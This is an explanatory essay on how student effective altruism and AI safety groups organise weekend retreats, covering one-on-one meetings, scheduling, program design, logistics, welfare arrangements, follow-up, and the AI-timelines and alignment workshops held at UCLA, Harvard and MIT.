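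A student meeting a professional might ask what the job involves from day to day, how the professional got it, which skills matter most, and what a good candidate would add to a résumé over the next year. Students can find much of this online, but Michelle Hutchinson writes in *How to have high impact conversations* (2024) that specialists often know things about their field that are hard to learn from outside. She runs the one-on-one team at 80,000 Hours, which speaks to about 1,500 people a year about their careers and introduces some of them to specialists. Like Wasil, she finds that meeting a professional can also make a career seem attainable.

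One reader who had been through this process found it surprisingly helpful to hear specialists just describe their careers. For this reader, small details clarified how people enter a field and what the alternatives are.

Professionals have less obvious reasons to spend a weekend answering students' questions. Some may be hiring, and one of Hutchinson's clearest cases for an introduction is between a hiring manager and someone with the right background. The conference-goer gives a more general reason, which is that professionals have more impact when they help someone else do more good. Many people also like being asked for advice. Hutchinson adds that professionals can be shy about offering it, because they are more aware of how far they still have to go than of what they have achieved.

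Hutchinson's team asks specialists to begin with open questions and to state the limits of their expertise, particularly in fields where experts disagree. Specialists can decline to give an opinion, or give one and mention that others disagree. This advice is useful for retreats too, because in a private conversation nobody else is there to object.

One reader agreed with the advice and suggested also gently challenging people's assumptions early on, since many have never considered options such as starting an organization. Another reader thought this was especially valuable for young people, who sometimes fix on one path because they don't know enough about the field. Both suggestions seem reasonable, but a professional who follows them has to be careful not to steer people toward a new assumption that is also untested.

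Preparation helps, but organizers can't rely on attendees to do it. At the fifth Midwest retreat, some attendees had not set any goals or thought about whom to meet until someone prompted them. The retreat's organizers had written a preparation document, but sent it to the student groups' organizers. A specialist who replied to Hutchinson found it extremely useful to get questions in advance, but warned that some people will give up on a meeting if they have to write even a few bullet points first.

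### How organizers form pairs

The simplest method is for organizers to assign partners. The London organizers paired people who did not know each other well but had something in common, such as an interest in the same cause. They had considered letting attendees choose their own partners but worried about upsetting anyone who wasn't chosen. At the end of the first day, attendees could request a particular partner by putting a note in a box that only the organizers would open. Between two and four people did so.

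Each London pair received an optional sheet of questions. Some pairs began with the first two, about when they realized they wanted to be altruistic and when they began to care about effectiveness. Starting with these questions led to long and not very productive conversations, so the organizer later moved them to the end.

At Yale, organizers assigned partners for walks at random or nearly so, and gave them a discussion sheet. Before the retreat, they circulated a "give and take" spreadsheet where people listed what they could offer help with and what they wanted help with. Organizers had to stress when people should return from the walks, and one pair upset a neighbor by wandering onto the lawn. At the third Yale retreat, everyone had to stay indoors because, under the house rules, being outside counted as loitering and could incur a high fee.

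The organizers of the 2022 Midwest retreat also assigned pairs and made the meetings compulsory. They thought newer members often hesitate to approach professionals or don't know which ones to approach, so they wanted to match each newer member with a professional at least once. Several late cancellations and additions forced the organizers to rearrange the pairs as the retreat was starting.

At later Midwest retreats, attendees arranged their own meetings by writing them in one another's notebooks. This lets people choose whom they meet, but they have to find someone in person to learn whether they are free. Other groups used a shared spreadsheet or matched people at random. Large conferences use Swapcard, a commercial scheduling app, which the Bass Lake organizers considered too complicated and expensive for a retreat.

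They therefore built their own app, Pairwise, largely by telling an AI coding tool what they wanted. Gilbert, who did most of the work, explains that attendees sign in through a link, mark when they are free and browse the other attendees. The app shows when two people are both available, and either can request a meeting. The software is open source. Aiden and colleagues report that people at the Bass Lake and Indiana retreats used it to schedule more than 300 one-on-ones, although early bugs made some annoying to book. People scheduled about 5 each on average, and a few scheduled more than 20.

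People also have unscheduled one-on-ones, often on walks. The first Midwest retreat included a sunset walk, which its organizers liked because it broke up the larger group and led to more personal conversations. Unscheduled conversations take no work to arrange, but they favor people who are comfortable approaching strangers.

### How attendees rated them

At the London weekend, the organizers asked people to rate how useful each activity had been for having a greater positive impact, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 30-minute one-on-ones had the highest average, 6.8 from 24 people, followed by a careers session with 5.9 from 16 people. A discussion of diversity in EA averaged 4.2 from 10 people. When asked what they had enjoyed most, six people named one-on-ones, which was the most common answer.

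The scores are hard to interpret. The organizer added amounts of money to the scale just before handing out the form, so that a 3 meant £100 and a 10 meant £100,000, about what a change of career might be worth. Some people took this literally and gave everything low marks, while others ignored it. One person considered the weekend 10 to 30 times as valuable as the alternative but rated no activity above 4. To correct for this, the organizer rescaled each person's ratings to fit their opinion of the weekend as a whole. One-on-ones still came first, scoring 7.3 against 6.6 for the careers session.

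This was a weekend in an office, and attendees slept elsewhere. The organizers later ran an afternoon with a picnic and three one-on-ones for each attendee. Of the roughly eight people they asked for feedback, almost all preferred it to an ordinary social. People evidently enjoy arranged conversations without a residential retreat, but nobody has tested whether the conversations help them more at one.

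Yale's results were similar but less decisive. In spring 2019, respondents rated a closing circle, in which people thanked one another, as the most valuable activity. One-on-ones tied for second with dinner discussion groups and a session on building the movement and talking about EA. That fall, respondents rated one-on-ones the most enjoyable activity, but very few people responded.

In written answers after the first Midwest retreat, attendees consistently described one-on-ones as the most valuable part, and some wanted more time for them. But they rated the assigned one-on-ones only 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the professionals' panel and 3.5 for time spent working on career plans. The organizers suspected that people had got more from spontaneous one-on-ones than from assigned ones.

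That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Only 15 people answered the survey, and they disagreed a lot. For example, some named the professionals' panel among the most valuable parts of the weekend, and others named it among the least. The late changes to the pairs may also have produced worse matches than the organizers planned. An average also hides variation. Someone who had a dull assigned conversation and an excellent unplanned one could call one-on-ones the best part of the retreat and still give the pairing session a 3.

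The organizers thought the assigned meetings were probably the most valuable part of the program, because without them people would have had far fewer one-on-ones, and less relevant ones. The organizer of the four-day retreat planned to let people choose some of their partners next time.

| Event | How people found partners | Result for one-on-ones |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2018 | Organizers assigned them | 6.8 out of 10 from 24 people, the highest score |
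| Yale, spring 2019 | Organizers assigned them semi-randomly | Tied for second in value |
| Midwest, 2022 | Organizers assigned them, with others arising by chance | 3.6 out of 5 for assigned pairs; first in written answers |
| Midwest, 2026 | Attendees booked them in Pairwise | 5.54 useful meetings per person, from 36 people |

The 2026 figure measures something different, since the organizers asked attendees how many useful one-on-ones they had had. They gave the Pairwise app much of the credit and called it a dramatic improvement on notebooks. However, they had also increased the number of one-on-one slots from six to eight, so it is hard to separate the app's effect from that of the extra time.

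### Why the choice of partner matters

At a retreat with 49 people, such as the fifth Midwest retreat, each person can have scheduled one-on-ones with only a small fraction of the others. There are 1,176 possible pairs (49 × 48 ÷ 2), but at most 24 can meet in any one slot, with one person left over. Eight slots would therefore allow at most 192 meetings, covering about 16 percent of the possible pairs.

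Meetings with professionals are scarcer still. Nine professionals with eight slots each can offer 72 meetings to 40 students, or 1.8 per student. In each slot, the 31 students who aren't meeting a professional can form 15 pairs, for a total of 120 meetings over the weekend, or six per student. Most of a student's one-on-ones will therefore be with other students. With Levin's suggested proportion, a retreat of this size would have about 5 professionals and 44 other attendees, and the professionals could offer only 40 meetings, fewer than one per other attendee.

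These are upper limits, because professionals also give talks, which take time away from one-on-ones, and may want to rest or speak to one another. If each of the nine left two slots without meetings, they could offer 54 meetings. Some may also miss part of the weekend. The long drive to Bass Lake kept some guests and students away for about half of the retreat.

A student's interests narrow the choice further. If only one guest works on biosecurity, at most eight students can have a scheduled one-on-one with that person, so if 12 want one, four will miss out even if other professionals have free slots. At the 2026 Midwest retreat, a student interested in a career in global health had no professional from that field to book.

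Booking systems also tend to favor confident and well-prepared students. If 10 of the 40 students each book four professionals as soon as the app opens, they will take 40 of the 72 meetings and leave 32 for the other 30 students, who probably include those who most need encouragement. Organizers could prevent this by first assigning every student one professional, which would use 40 meetings, and then opening the remaining 32 for booking. This would serve the Midwest organizers' purpose in assigning pairs in 2022 while still giving people some choice, as Pairwise does.

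One conference-goer complained that people fill their calendars early and then can't fit in someone they would rather meet. He or she suggested that everyone list the people they want to see and let an algorithm assign times. But if the algorithm reschedules meetings whenever somebody adds a name, people can't plan anything else, such as dinner with friends. A retreat could avoid this by collecting everyone's choices before the first evening and making the schedule once, though late cancellations would still disrupt it.

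Another regular attendee wanted to be able to book meetings of three or four people. If each of the nine professionals met two students at a time, there would be 144 places over eight slots, or an average of 3.6 meetings per student, twice as many as before. The second student might also ask something the first had not thought of. But a student who is unsure about a career, or about EA itself, may be less willing to say so in front of a classmate.

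## How the weekend is scheduled

One-on-ones fill only part of a retreat. In spring 2022, about 32 people from Harvard's EA group spent a weekend at a retreat center that served meals. Levin, who helped organize it, thought the program took about two hours to plan. The group had workshops it could reuse, and the organizers left much of the weekend free because they thought casual time together was probably very valuable.

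| Time | Program |
|---|---|
| Friday evening | Arrivals, conversation, board games |
| Saturday morning | Opening session, then hikes or free time |
| Saturday afternoon, first round | One-on-one walks, an "updating session" or an AI policy workshop |
| Saturday afternoon, second round | One-on-one walks, a "concept swap" or a forecasting workshop |
| Saturday afternoon, third round | One-on-one walks or an AI policy workshop |
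| Saturday evening | Hamming circles, then a hot tub and fire pit |
| Sunday morning | Walks and free time |
| Sunday afternoon | Career reflection, closing session, departure |

### Friday evening

The Harvard organizers planned only conversation and board games such as Pandemic for Friday, so that people who arrived late would miss nothing important. At Yale's spring 2019 retreat, the organizers ran icebreakers for the first group to reach the house, then had to repeat nearly all of them when a second group arrived. They still use icebreakers, because the start of a retreat can be very awkward without them, but they now give early arrivals something to do that the others can miss, according to McCurdy (2019) in *Yale Retreat Handover Doc*.

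The first Midwest retreat also began with social activities. The attendees came from different campuses and most had known about EA for less than a year, so the organizers thought they would need time to feel comfortable with one another. By the end of the evening, most had mixed well with students from other groups. One guest still wished the organizers had explained more clearly what they expected at each stage, for example by saying that Friday was only for meeting one another and that nobody had to start solving career problems yet.

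The Czech weekend of March 2018 began with much more work. After dinner and a 20-minute opening talk, CZEA, the national association that ran the weekend, taught double crux for an hour. It then spent half an hour explaining its own structure and held an exercise in giving feedback that ended at 10:20 p.m.

Two students doing double crux might disagree about whether a friend should take a government job or do a PhD first. If both their views depend on whether agencies hire people without doctorates for the work the friend wants, that question is the crux, and they can look up the answer instead of trading general arguments.

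The Czech organizers later listed the lack of an icebreaker among their mistakes. People who already know one another can probably start work on Friday evening, but half of the participants at the Czech weekend were not yet active in the association.

### Saturday

Organizers use the opening session to explain the program and the house rules. Harvard held its session on Saturday morning, after people had arrived. At one Yale retreat, attendees took turns reading the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles aloud. Several groups also teach the "Pac-Man rule", which asks people talking in a circle to leave a gap so that someone else can join. Czech attendees rated this rule 4.4 out of 5, but rated others only about 3.2, including a rule that put an interesting discussion ahead of the next talk.

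In the afternoon, Harvard's students chose between walks and workshops in each of three rounds. In the movement, "updating" means revising a belief in response to new evidence. In a concept swap, people explain ideas to one another.

Peer explanation was also the most popular activity at the Czech weekend. The organizers gave attendees a list of concepts, such as the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking a little too much. Attendees marked the ones they could explain and the ones they wanted to hear about, and the organizers matched them into small groups for three 15-minute rounds. Attendees rated every activity from 1 to 5 for usefulness, fun, learning and networking, and peer explanation scored very high on all four.

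This activity fits several of the principles CZEA used to design the program. The organizers wanted to mix experienced members with newcomers, because each group otherwise keeps to itself. They also wanted to avoid anything that felt like a classroom, for much the same reason as Levin. When people explain concepts to one another, a newcomer who studies economics can teach an experienced member something, and nobody has to sit through a lecture on a subject they already know.

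The organizers also had principles for the order of activities. They thought a weekend should have a dramatic arc, in which intensity builds to a climax, falls, and rises a little just before the end. They also considered whether each activity suited the state of mind the previous one would leave people in. For this reason they placed an undemanding session on Slack, Trello and other software late on Saturday morning, but people who already used these tools found it boring. Attendees most often named this session and the information about the association as the least useful parts of the program.

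The organizers saved their talk on common mistakes of EA students for Saturday night because they thought people would find the subject less strange after a day together. The talk, which covered how not to become a "depressive altruist", turned out to be quite funny.

Harvard's Hamming circles, also on Saturday night, are named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician who asked colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. In a Hamming circle, each person in a small group describes the most important problem they face, and the others help them think about it. The problem might be a choice between two degrees or a habit of never finishing applications.

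One frequent retreat-goer found Hamming circles helpful but very intense, and had joined them only when they already trusted the people and someone experienced was leading. This is a reason to hold the circles after a day of walks and workshops rather than on Friday. It is also a reason to run another activity at the same time, as Harvard did with its afternoon workshops, so that a student who doesn't want to discuss a personal problem isn't the only one who leaves.

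Organized sessions tend to go badly late in the evening. The Midwest organizers planned lightning talks (very short presentations) for 9 p.m., but they didn't happen because people wanted to relax. At Yale's fall 2019 retreat, the few people who answered the survey found a late session on planning the semester the least enjoyable part of the program. McCurdy now recommends an energizing activity beforehand, though an earlier slot might work better.

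### Career work and the last day

The Harvard retreat left career reflection until Sunday afternoon. The Midwest organizers put it on Saturday, between a day for getting acquainted and a day for next steps. They intended the high point of the weekend to be a workshop led by an adviser from 80,000 Hours, who caught COVID and led it by video.

Career workshops generate long lists of tasks that people often forget once they get home, so the organizers added career sprints, blocks of time in which each person starts on one of these tasks, such as drafting an application. Attendees rated the career workshop 3.3 out of 5, about the same as the sprints.

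Before one retreat, the organizers went through the draft schedule from start to finish, imagining how each part would feel and whether attendees would still have the energy for it. They still planned too much and had to cancel a few events. They had told attendees that everything was optional, but suspected that a full timetable made people in the middle of a good conversation feel they ought to be somewhere else.

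The highest-rated session at the 2026 Bath retreat produced a plan for the group. Members of the old and new committees drew on a large sheet of paper how they thought the group achieved its aims, then worked backward to decide which programs to run. They also listed the tasks involved in running the group, and people chose the ones that appealed to them. The organizer rates the session 9 out of 10 for usefulness in *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026* and reports that responses to the feedback form agreed.

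The talk on agency, risk-taking and habits, which scored 5, covered so many methods that people may not have known which to try first. It also included writing down goals, as another session already had. The organizer thought it might have been better for everyone to read the blog posts behind the talk and discuss which ideas they could use.

At Yale's spring 2019 retreat, members also spent part of the time planning the semester's discussions and socials, which McCurdy found very productive. These sessions had a clear result that the group needed, whereas nobody could tell by the end of the Bath talk whether anyone had become more agentic. But handover planning is useful mainly to people who run a group. At a regional retreat where most students aren't organizers, the closest equivalent is probably career planning. The Bath organizer rated career planning 7 out of 10 and thought the most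 useful part was setting concrete tasks for the summer.

Retreats often end with a round of thanks, like the closing circle that Yale's members rated highly. The Midwest organizers advise other organizers to thank people whom nobody else has mentioned. Yale's organizers have everyone clean the house before lunch on the last day and hold a final fun activity afterward, because people tend to remember how they felt at the end. At the Czech weekend, some people who lived far away left partway through Sunday and missed the closing.

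### Talks in parallel

The Bass Lake and Indiana retreats both ran talks in parallel in April 2026. AK and colleagues, who organized the Bass Lake retreat, thought this had worked well, while the Indiana organizers considered it a mistake.

The Bass Lake retreat offered an introductory and an advanced talk in each slot because most students knew either a lot about EA or little. Earlier student retreats had given everyone the same introductory talks one after another, which would have bored the students who knew a lot. The Czech organizers had the same problem but only one lecture room, and they regretted sometimes pitching talks to the least informed person there.

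In Indiana, where fewer students were new to the ideas, the organizers divided the audience by interest rather than by knowledge. They had previously urged students to attend every professional's talk, but now they wanted to fit in talks with narrower appeal. They later decided the extra talks had not been worth the time, since the best talks are much better than the rest.

Both conclusions could therefore be correct. Parallel talks can help when students want different talks, as long as organizers don't use them to add more. Suppose organizers have six one-hour talks. In a single track, everyone sits through six hours. In two tracks, the talks take three hours, and each student hears the three that suit them best. But if organizers fill all six hours with 12 talks, students still sit through six hours, and the average talk is probably worse.

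The Bass Lake organizers also concluded that they had scheduled far too many talks, which took up seven hours. Attendees complained that the program was tiring, long and too structured. The organizers now recommend long breaks, games or hikes earlier in the day, and more debates and other interactive sessions in place of lectures. One frequent retreat-goer suggests scheduling events only from about 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. and cutting whatever doesn't fit.

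Neither group published ratings comparing parallel talks with a single track, so these are the organizers' judgments. They agree that a retreat should have fewer talks, which is the safer conclusion.

### Travel, beds, food and internet access

A long journey can take up much of the first evening. The drive to Bass Lake left almost no time for socializing on Friday. AK and colleagues also spent a lot of time working out how to transport food and chairs. They concluded that the scenery had added little and that a venue about an hour from Berkeley would have been better. But it rained all weekend and the students were indoors for most of the program, so the retreat was a poor test of Levin's idea that natural surroundings help people reflect.

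Most attendees in Indiana had less than a two-hour drive, and the organizers had no real trouble with transport. Distance matters for groups without cars. Yale held its first retreat in a rural area, and students struggled to find rides back to campus. The Bath group had one car, so someone had to make repeated trips to the railway station.

Yale's organizers look for at least one bed for every two people and would like three for every four, or 9 to 13 beds for a group of 18. Many students will sleep on a couch for one night, but 4 of the 17 people at the fall 2019 retreat said they were unwilling to go without a bed. When Yale let people sort out beds for themselves, some slept badly because they hadn't found anyone to share with. Organizers now ask people individually whom they would share with, and McCurdy recommends putting names on the doors and beds.

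Sleep matters more when people stay two nights, with a full day in between. Many attendees at Bass Lake slept badly, and the organizers recommend more beds per person, with air mattresses and blankets to fill any gaps. The Midwest organizers rented two houses just for sleeping, 15 minutes from the main one, and the professionals appreciated the better rest. The drawback is that people who go to bed early have to leave the late conversations, which supporters consider one of the main reasons to stay overnight.

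Organizers can easily underestimate how much food they need. The Bass Lake retreat nearly ran short on Saturday night. Yale's organizers once ordered what a restaurant recommended for 18 people, and it wasn't enough. The Cambridge notes they worked from suggest 4,000 calories per person per day, roughly twice what many adults need, so organizers who follow them will probably have leftovers. At the Czech weekend, people rated the vegan food and the tea 9 out of 10, and the organizers thought the snack table was a natural place to meet.

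About 60 percent of the retreats that Farestvedt studied had home-cooked food. Three of the 15 people interviewed said without prompting that cooking or volunteering together had brought people closer. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises organizers to make sure that everyone contributes, so nobody feels that others aren't doing their share. Yale has always ordered food because cooking takes time from the program.

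The Bath group's house had an internet connection of at most 1 megabit per second, which was too slow for people to start applications during the career session. On the last morning of the program, the organizer replaced a planned activity with a blog post that everyone read and discussed. This went well, and the organizer now recommends preparing backup sessions and checking the internet speed before booking a venue.

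### Spare organizers, illness and insurance

A retreat also needs people whose only job is to keep it running, because, as Levin pointed out, nobody can lead a workshop while driving to pick up lunch. At the first Midwest retreat, one organizer greeted people and answered questions, and another handled supplies and meals. Each job took almost the whole weekend. The retreat had about one organizer for every six guests, but the team still wished it had more help with routine tasks. At Bass Lake, the four organizers recruited volunteers during the event, including one who took on a growing share of the operations work. The organizers slept very little and thought this had probably led to mistakes.

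Spare organizers are especially useful when somebody falls ill. One of the Midwest organizers tested positive for COVID the day before the retreat, and the others had to take over that person's sessions. When two people tested positive on Sunday morning, the team isolated them and moved everyone else outdoors. The team had no detailed plan for this because they had found the subject too unpleasant to discuss beforehand. They canceled some of that day's sessions, including those on how to keep making progress after the weekend.

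AK and colleagues initially treated event insurance as a high priority and started arranging it several times, but never got any. Nobody was seriously hurt at Bass Lake, but 63 people had traveled to rented houses three hours away, and a student group is unlikely to have the money to deal with a serious accident. The organizers also lost track of other tasks during planning, until they began recording their meetings and using an AI tool to extract to-do lists.

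### A named person for welfare concerns

The most detailed welfare advice for these weekends is in the 2023 *Guide to safe and inclusive events by GWWC and OFTW*, from Giving What We Can and One for the World, two organizations that encourage people to give to effective charities. The guide draws heavily on the Centre for Effective Altruism's advice about community health at retreats. "Community health" is the movement's term for preventing and dealing with harassment, conflict and distress. The Centre's *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture*, from April 2026, still directs organizers to the guide.

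It recommends at least two volunteers per event, and about one for every ten attendees. One person should be responsible for safety and ready to drop other tasks at any time, so it can't be the organizer who is collecting dinner. At the start, organizers should announce who this person is, what behavior they won't accept, and how they will handle reports, including what they can keep confidential. They should also agree in advance on who will ask someone to leave if necessary.

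If an attendee reports harassment, the contact person should first make sure there is enough time to listen. They should explain whether they can keep the report confidential, ask what the attendee would like to happen, and say what they will do next and when. They should write down the attendee's account as soon as possible. According to the guide, organizers should call the authorities if someone is in physical danger.

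Much of the other advice concerns sleeping arrangements. Organizers should always offer people a room with others of their own gender, or their own room if they need one, and let them change rooms if they become uncomfortable. A spare room is useful for anyone who falls ill or needs to be alone. Quiet hours, perhaps from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., help people who want to sleep. Yale asks people whether they will share a bed, which is consistent with this advice only if they feel free to refuse. Refusing may be difficult when the person asking runs the group.

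Giving What We Can and One for the World also advise organizers to avoid alcohol unless they have a strong reason to serve it. Most American undergraduates are under 21, the legal drinking age. Their guide also warns about differences in power, such as those between older and younger attendees or between grant reviewers and applicants. This warning applies to retreats with professional guests, who may later help decide whether a student gets a job or funding.

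At Yale, students who feel uncomfortable can talk to the organizers or use an anonymous form. That may not be enough if the complaint is about an organizer, so it helps to have a contact outside the group. Charlotte Darnell, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, has particular experience with problems in university groups and as a contact person at retreats. Before sharing any details, organizers can ask the Centre's community health team, anonymously if they wish, how it would handle a situation. If the concern is about a Centre employee, the team has to inform its legal team and may pass the matter to human resources.

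### After the weekend

Yale's planning timeline includes at least one event in the week after the retreat, such as a dinner or a discussion, so that people who came home enthusiastic soon have something to do. Few other groups describe a plan like this. CZEA held a "job fair" for volunteers on the Sunday of its retreat, but had prepared no way to involve newly motivated people immediately after the weekend, and acknowledged that some may have lost interest.

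Farestvedt recommends giving people specific next steps, for example by holding a session where they apply for career advice from 80,000 Hours. Students who apply at the retreat need less follow-up than those who plan to apply later. But AK and colleagues found it hard to get a large group to open their laptops or write down next steps all at once. They had more success when they spoke to people individually or made the task part of a structured session.

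Follow-up is often missing, partly because organizers are tired and behind on their coursework by Sunday night. Farestvedt found that running a retreat generally hurt student organizers' academic work. After regional retreats, attendees also return to different campuses, where the organizers can't easily invite them to dinner. The Midwest organizers suggest writing to attendees, perhaps twice, to encourage them to contact the people they met. Before the retreat begins, an organizer on each campus could also set a date for a local meeting afterward.

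The time of year also matters, because a group that holds its retreat in September has most of a semester left to meet again. The two large retreats of April 2026 took place near the end of the academic year, and the Bath group went away in June, after exams. Its members left with tasks for the summer, when they would no longer see each other every week.

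## How AI safety groups run their retreats

AI safety retreats have the same shared meals, walks and one-on-ones as other student retreats, but they focus on a single subject. Many attendees can already program or do research, so organizers can ask them to spend part of the weekend on the field's open questions. The guests are mostly researchers, and much of the conversation is about how soon very capable AI will arrive.

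### Forecasting at UCLA

UCLA's group devoted its 2022 forecasting weekend entirely to "timelines", the field's term for forecasts of how soon advanced AI will arrive. The organizers wanted attendees to form an "inside view", a forecast based on their own analysis of current AI systems rather than on what well-known researchers believe. McCline points out that most people don't take the risk from AI seriously, while some prominent members of the community see virtually no chance of humanity surviving the century. The organizers thought such a serious question deserved careful work.

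The 12 attendees came from UCLA, Harvard, UC Irvine and UC Berkeley. Nine were undergraduates and three were graduate students, and most already planned a career in AI safety. The organizers asked them how AI might do harm in practice and how developers would most probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They also asked how much anyone's sense of urgency should change in response to recent results such as Gato, a single DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm.

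McCline thought that having a report to write on Saturday kept conversations focused. Attendees could have written one at home, but they reportedly found it helpful to try out ideas on others who cared about the subject. One attendee had previously relied on a weighted average of senior researchers' views, and so couldn't tell what a new result should change. By the end of the weekend, they had a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive and predictions about which innovations would come first. Attendees can later check their reports against events, which is harder to do with a general impression from a talk.

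The organizers say they spent Sunday "directing positive peer pressure" toward applications and projects. Few organizers describe their methods so frankly. Critics of retreats object mainly to pressure on people's beliefs, whereas most of these attendees had already chosen the field and were being pushed to act on their plans. But those plans seem more urgent to someone who expects AGI soon, and the attendees had just spent a day discussing when AGI might arrive with people who mostly agreed.

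McCline reports that most attendees, heavily influenced by Gato, forecast AGI in under 15 years. The organizers wished they had invited machine learning experts who expected it to take longer, because they thought more varied opinions would have led to more defensible beliefs.

One commenter went further and called the group a biased sample, saying it included no postdocs, industry researchers or heads of laboratories. The commenter asked how many attendees had ever built an AI system for practical use. In the commenter's experience, people who have built one run into strange failures that nobody publishes, so they expect slower progress.

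The objection is sound if anyone treats the reports as evidence about when AGI will arrive. Twelve people who signed up for a weekend on AI timelines can't represent informed opinion. The organizers mainly wanted attendees to practice forming a view, but skeptics would have helped with that too, because someone who disagrees is more likely to find the weak step in an argument. The forecasts are now of historical interest, since the attendees made them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when a timeline of under 15 years counted as short.

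Attendees gave the weekend an average rating of 9.1 out of 10. The organizers call this a net promoter score, but a true Net Promoter Score is the share of 9s and 10s minus the share of low ratings. The 9.1 is therefore not directly comparable to the scores that conferences publish.

The subject also carries a risk that a career-planning weekend does not. Another commenter warned that spreading a clever new answer to the question of how to build AGI could be dangerous, and advised organizers to consult knowledgeable people before raising the question at a retreat.

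McCline strongly recommends that other groups run small weekends on technical questions, but only tentatively recommends weekends on timelines. Timelines are easier for students to approach, but McCline thought understanding the main research programs probably matters more for deciding what to do next. The organizers also guessed that the conversations would have been much shallower with more than 15 people.

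### Working on open problems

Ament, who had helped plan the timelines retreat, organized a later UCLA weekend research workshop on theoretical alignment, which tries to work out in principle how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Progress in this area is hard to recognize, and Ament thought this discouraged people from trying it. Ament wanted the weekend to help them find out whether they were good at it.

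Fifteen people attended from UCLA, Berkeley, Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California and Boston University. Ten were undergraduates, and the others were PhD candidates or early in their careers. All had some experience with research, AI safety and machine learning. After an introductory presentation, Ament paired people with similar research interests, and they spent most of the weekend working on a list of open problems. Each group could discuss its proposal with Thomas Kwa, a contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory. On Sunday the groups presented their progress.

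Attendees worked hard, and Ament thought the research was quite good for such a short period. The average rating was 8.75. If people rated in whole numbers, 15 ratings can't average 8.75, so at most 12 attendees answered.

Some attendees wanted more structure, such as scheduled time with Kwa or optional group activities between research periods. Students at Bass Lake, whose retreat had a long program of talks, had wanted less structure, but an alignment researcher who is stuck on a problem may welcome an interruption. Ament planned to add expert lectures and team-building events to future workshops.

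Many attendees also found the problems too narrow to let them pursue what interested them most. Ament suggested letting people change topics midway if their partner and the organizers agreed. With more open-ended questions, people would have more freedom but might make less progress by Sunday.

Ament estimated that the workshop "very roughly" doubled the number of people who had seriously worked on these problems in the past year. The problems came from a research program's application form, which had received about 15 answers. The estimate leaves out anyone who tried the problems without applying, but it illustrates how few people work on some questions in the field. It doesn't measure the quality of the work, and experts had not yet given feedback on the groups' written proposals when Ament described the event.

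### The Harvard and MIT weekends

Most student groups could not find enough people qualified for a workshop like Ament's. The Harvard and MIT groups recruited on a much larger scale in fall 2022 and held two retreats for a total of 85 people. Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan organized both. The students, who included many of the most engaged members of the introductory course, met their discussion leaders and research mentors, as well as guests from outside the universities.

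The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment list retreat guests from six organizations: OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models; Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted; Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong; the Global Challenges Project, which holds workshops for students; and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of groups like these. The organizers thought several guests had sped up students' careers, and reported that multiple attendees at each retreat said they were significantly more likely to enter AI safety.

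These groups advertised AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem and secondarily as a way to do good. They promoted their courses to students in advanced computer science and mathematics classes, partly through friends. The organizers thought this worked well, but students who come for the mathematics may not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. An organizer at the University of Southern California said that many members there enjoyed coding assignments but remained unconvinced of the danger. A weekend with people who have changed careers because of that danger may matter more to such students than another technical talk.

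A smaller group would struggle to copy the courses, new office and retreats. More than a dozen organizers each worked over 10 hours a week on them, and almost every discussion leader had done research on the subject they taught.

The Harvard group, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) still hold a joint weekend every semester, according to MAIA's *Get Involved*. Attendees at past events have replicated research papers and built transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, from scratch. AISST also mentions the weekends to prospective students in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, since they can attend and meet researchers while still taking the course.

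HAIST's *AI Policy Workshop* gives the program for a weekend on policy, dated Friday 29 to Sunday 31 March, which fits 2024. Buses left Harvard and MIT at about 4 p.m. for the Essex Woods Retreat Center, north of Boston. After dinner and a 45-minute opening session, Levin, by then at Open Philanthropy, gave an overview of the field at 8 p.m., and the rest of the evening was free. The organizers used GPT-4 to draw a visual schedule and warned everyone that it might be wrong.

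The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organizers also asked attendees not to repeat anything that only a few people could have told them. Under these rules, guests from companies or governments can speak more freely, and students can express doubts without worrying about future employers. The rules also make it harder for students to check what they hear, because a student who asks a professor about a claim back on campus can't say how well placed the speaker was to know.

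Students from Columbia attended the April 2025 workshop, also at Essex Woods, and met groups from Boston University and Georgia Tech. Their group, CAIAC, lists six speakers in its *News*. David Bau of Northeastern University and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin were the academics. The others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Sam Marks, the speaker from Anthropic, had organized the introductory course at Harvard and MIT in fall 2022.

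| Weekend | Organizations of known guests |
|---|---|
| Fall 2022, two retreats | Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic, Lightcone, Global Challenges Project, Open Philanthropy |
| March, probably 2024 (policy) | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2025 | Northeastern, University of Texas at Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR |
| Late March 2026 | Northeastern, Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR, Atlas Computing |

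The lists are incomplete, especially for the policy weekend, but a few employers appear repeatedly. Anthropic and Redwood Research sent people in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Students can learn at these weekends what such employers want, but may hear much less about other routes into the field. A funder also attended in 2022, which gave students who wanted grants a reason to agree with someone who might approve their applications.

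### One student's weekend in 2026

*Are we cooked?* (2026) is a Carnegie Mellon student's long account of attending the Harvard and MIT groups' workshop in late March 2026. The student wrote most of it at the airport and on the flight home, and warns that many of the ideas are incomplete. The student also wrote down their opinions on the way there, so readers can compare them with what the student thought afterward.

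Before the workshop, the student strongly opposed working for AI companies and thought these companies used talk of an arms race with China to escape regulation. The student wanted an academic career and believed that the world would not end within five years and that nobody should drop out of college. The student later said these views had not been quite so extreme.

On Friday evening, Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience for their probabilities that AI would kill more than a billion people in various scenarios, such as under different kinds of regulation. The student liked this talk best that day because it was a fun way to get people to think. The exercise also shows how much people disagree, although people who announce their numbers in front of others may be influenced by the others' answers.

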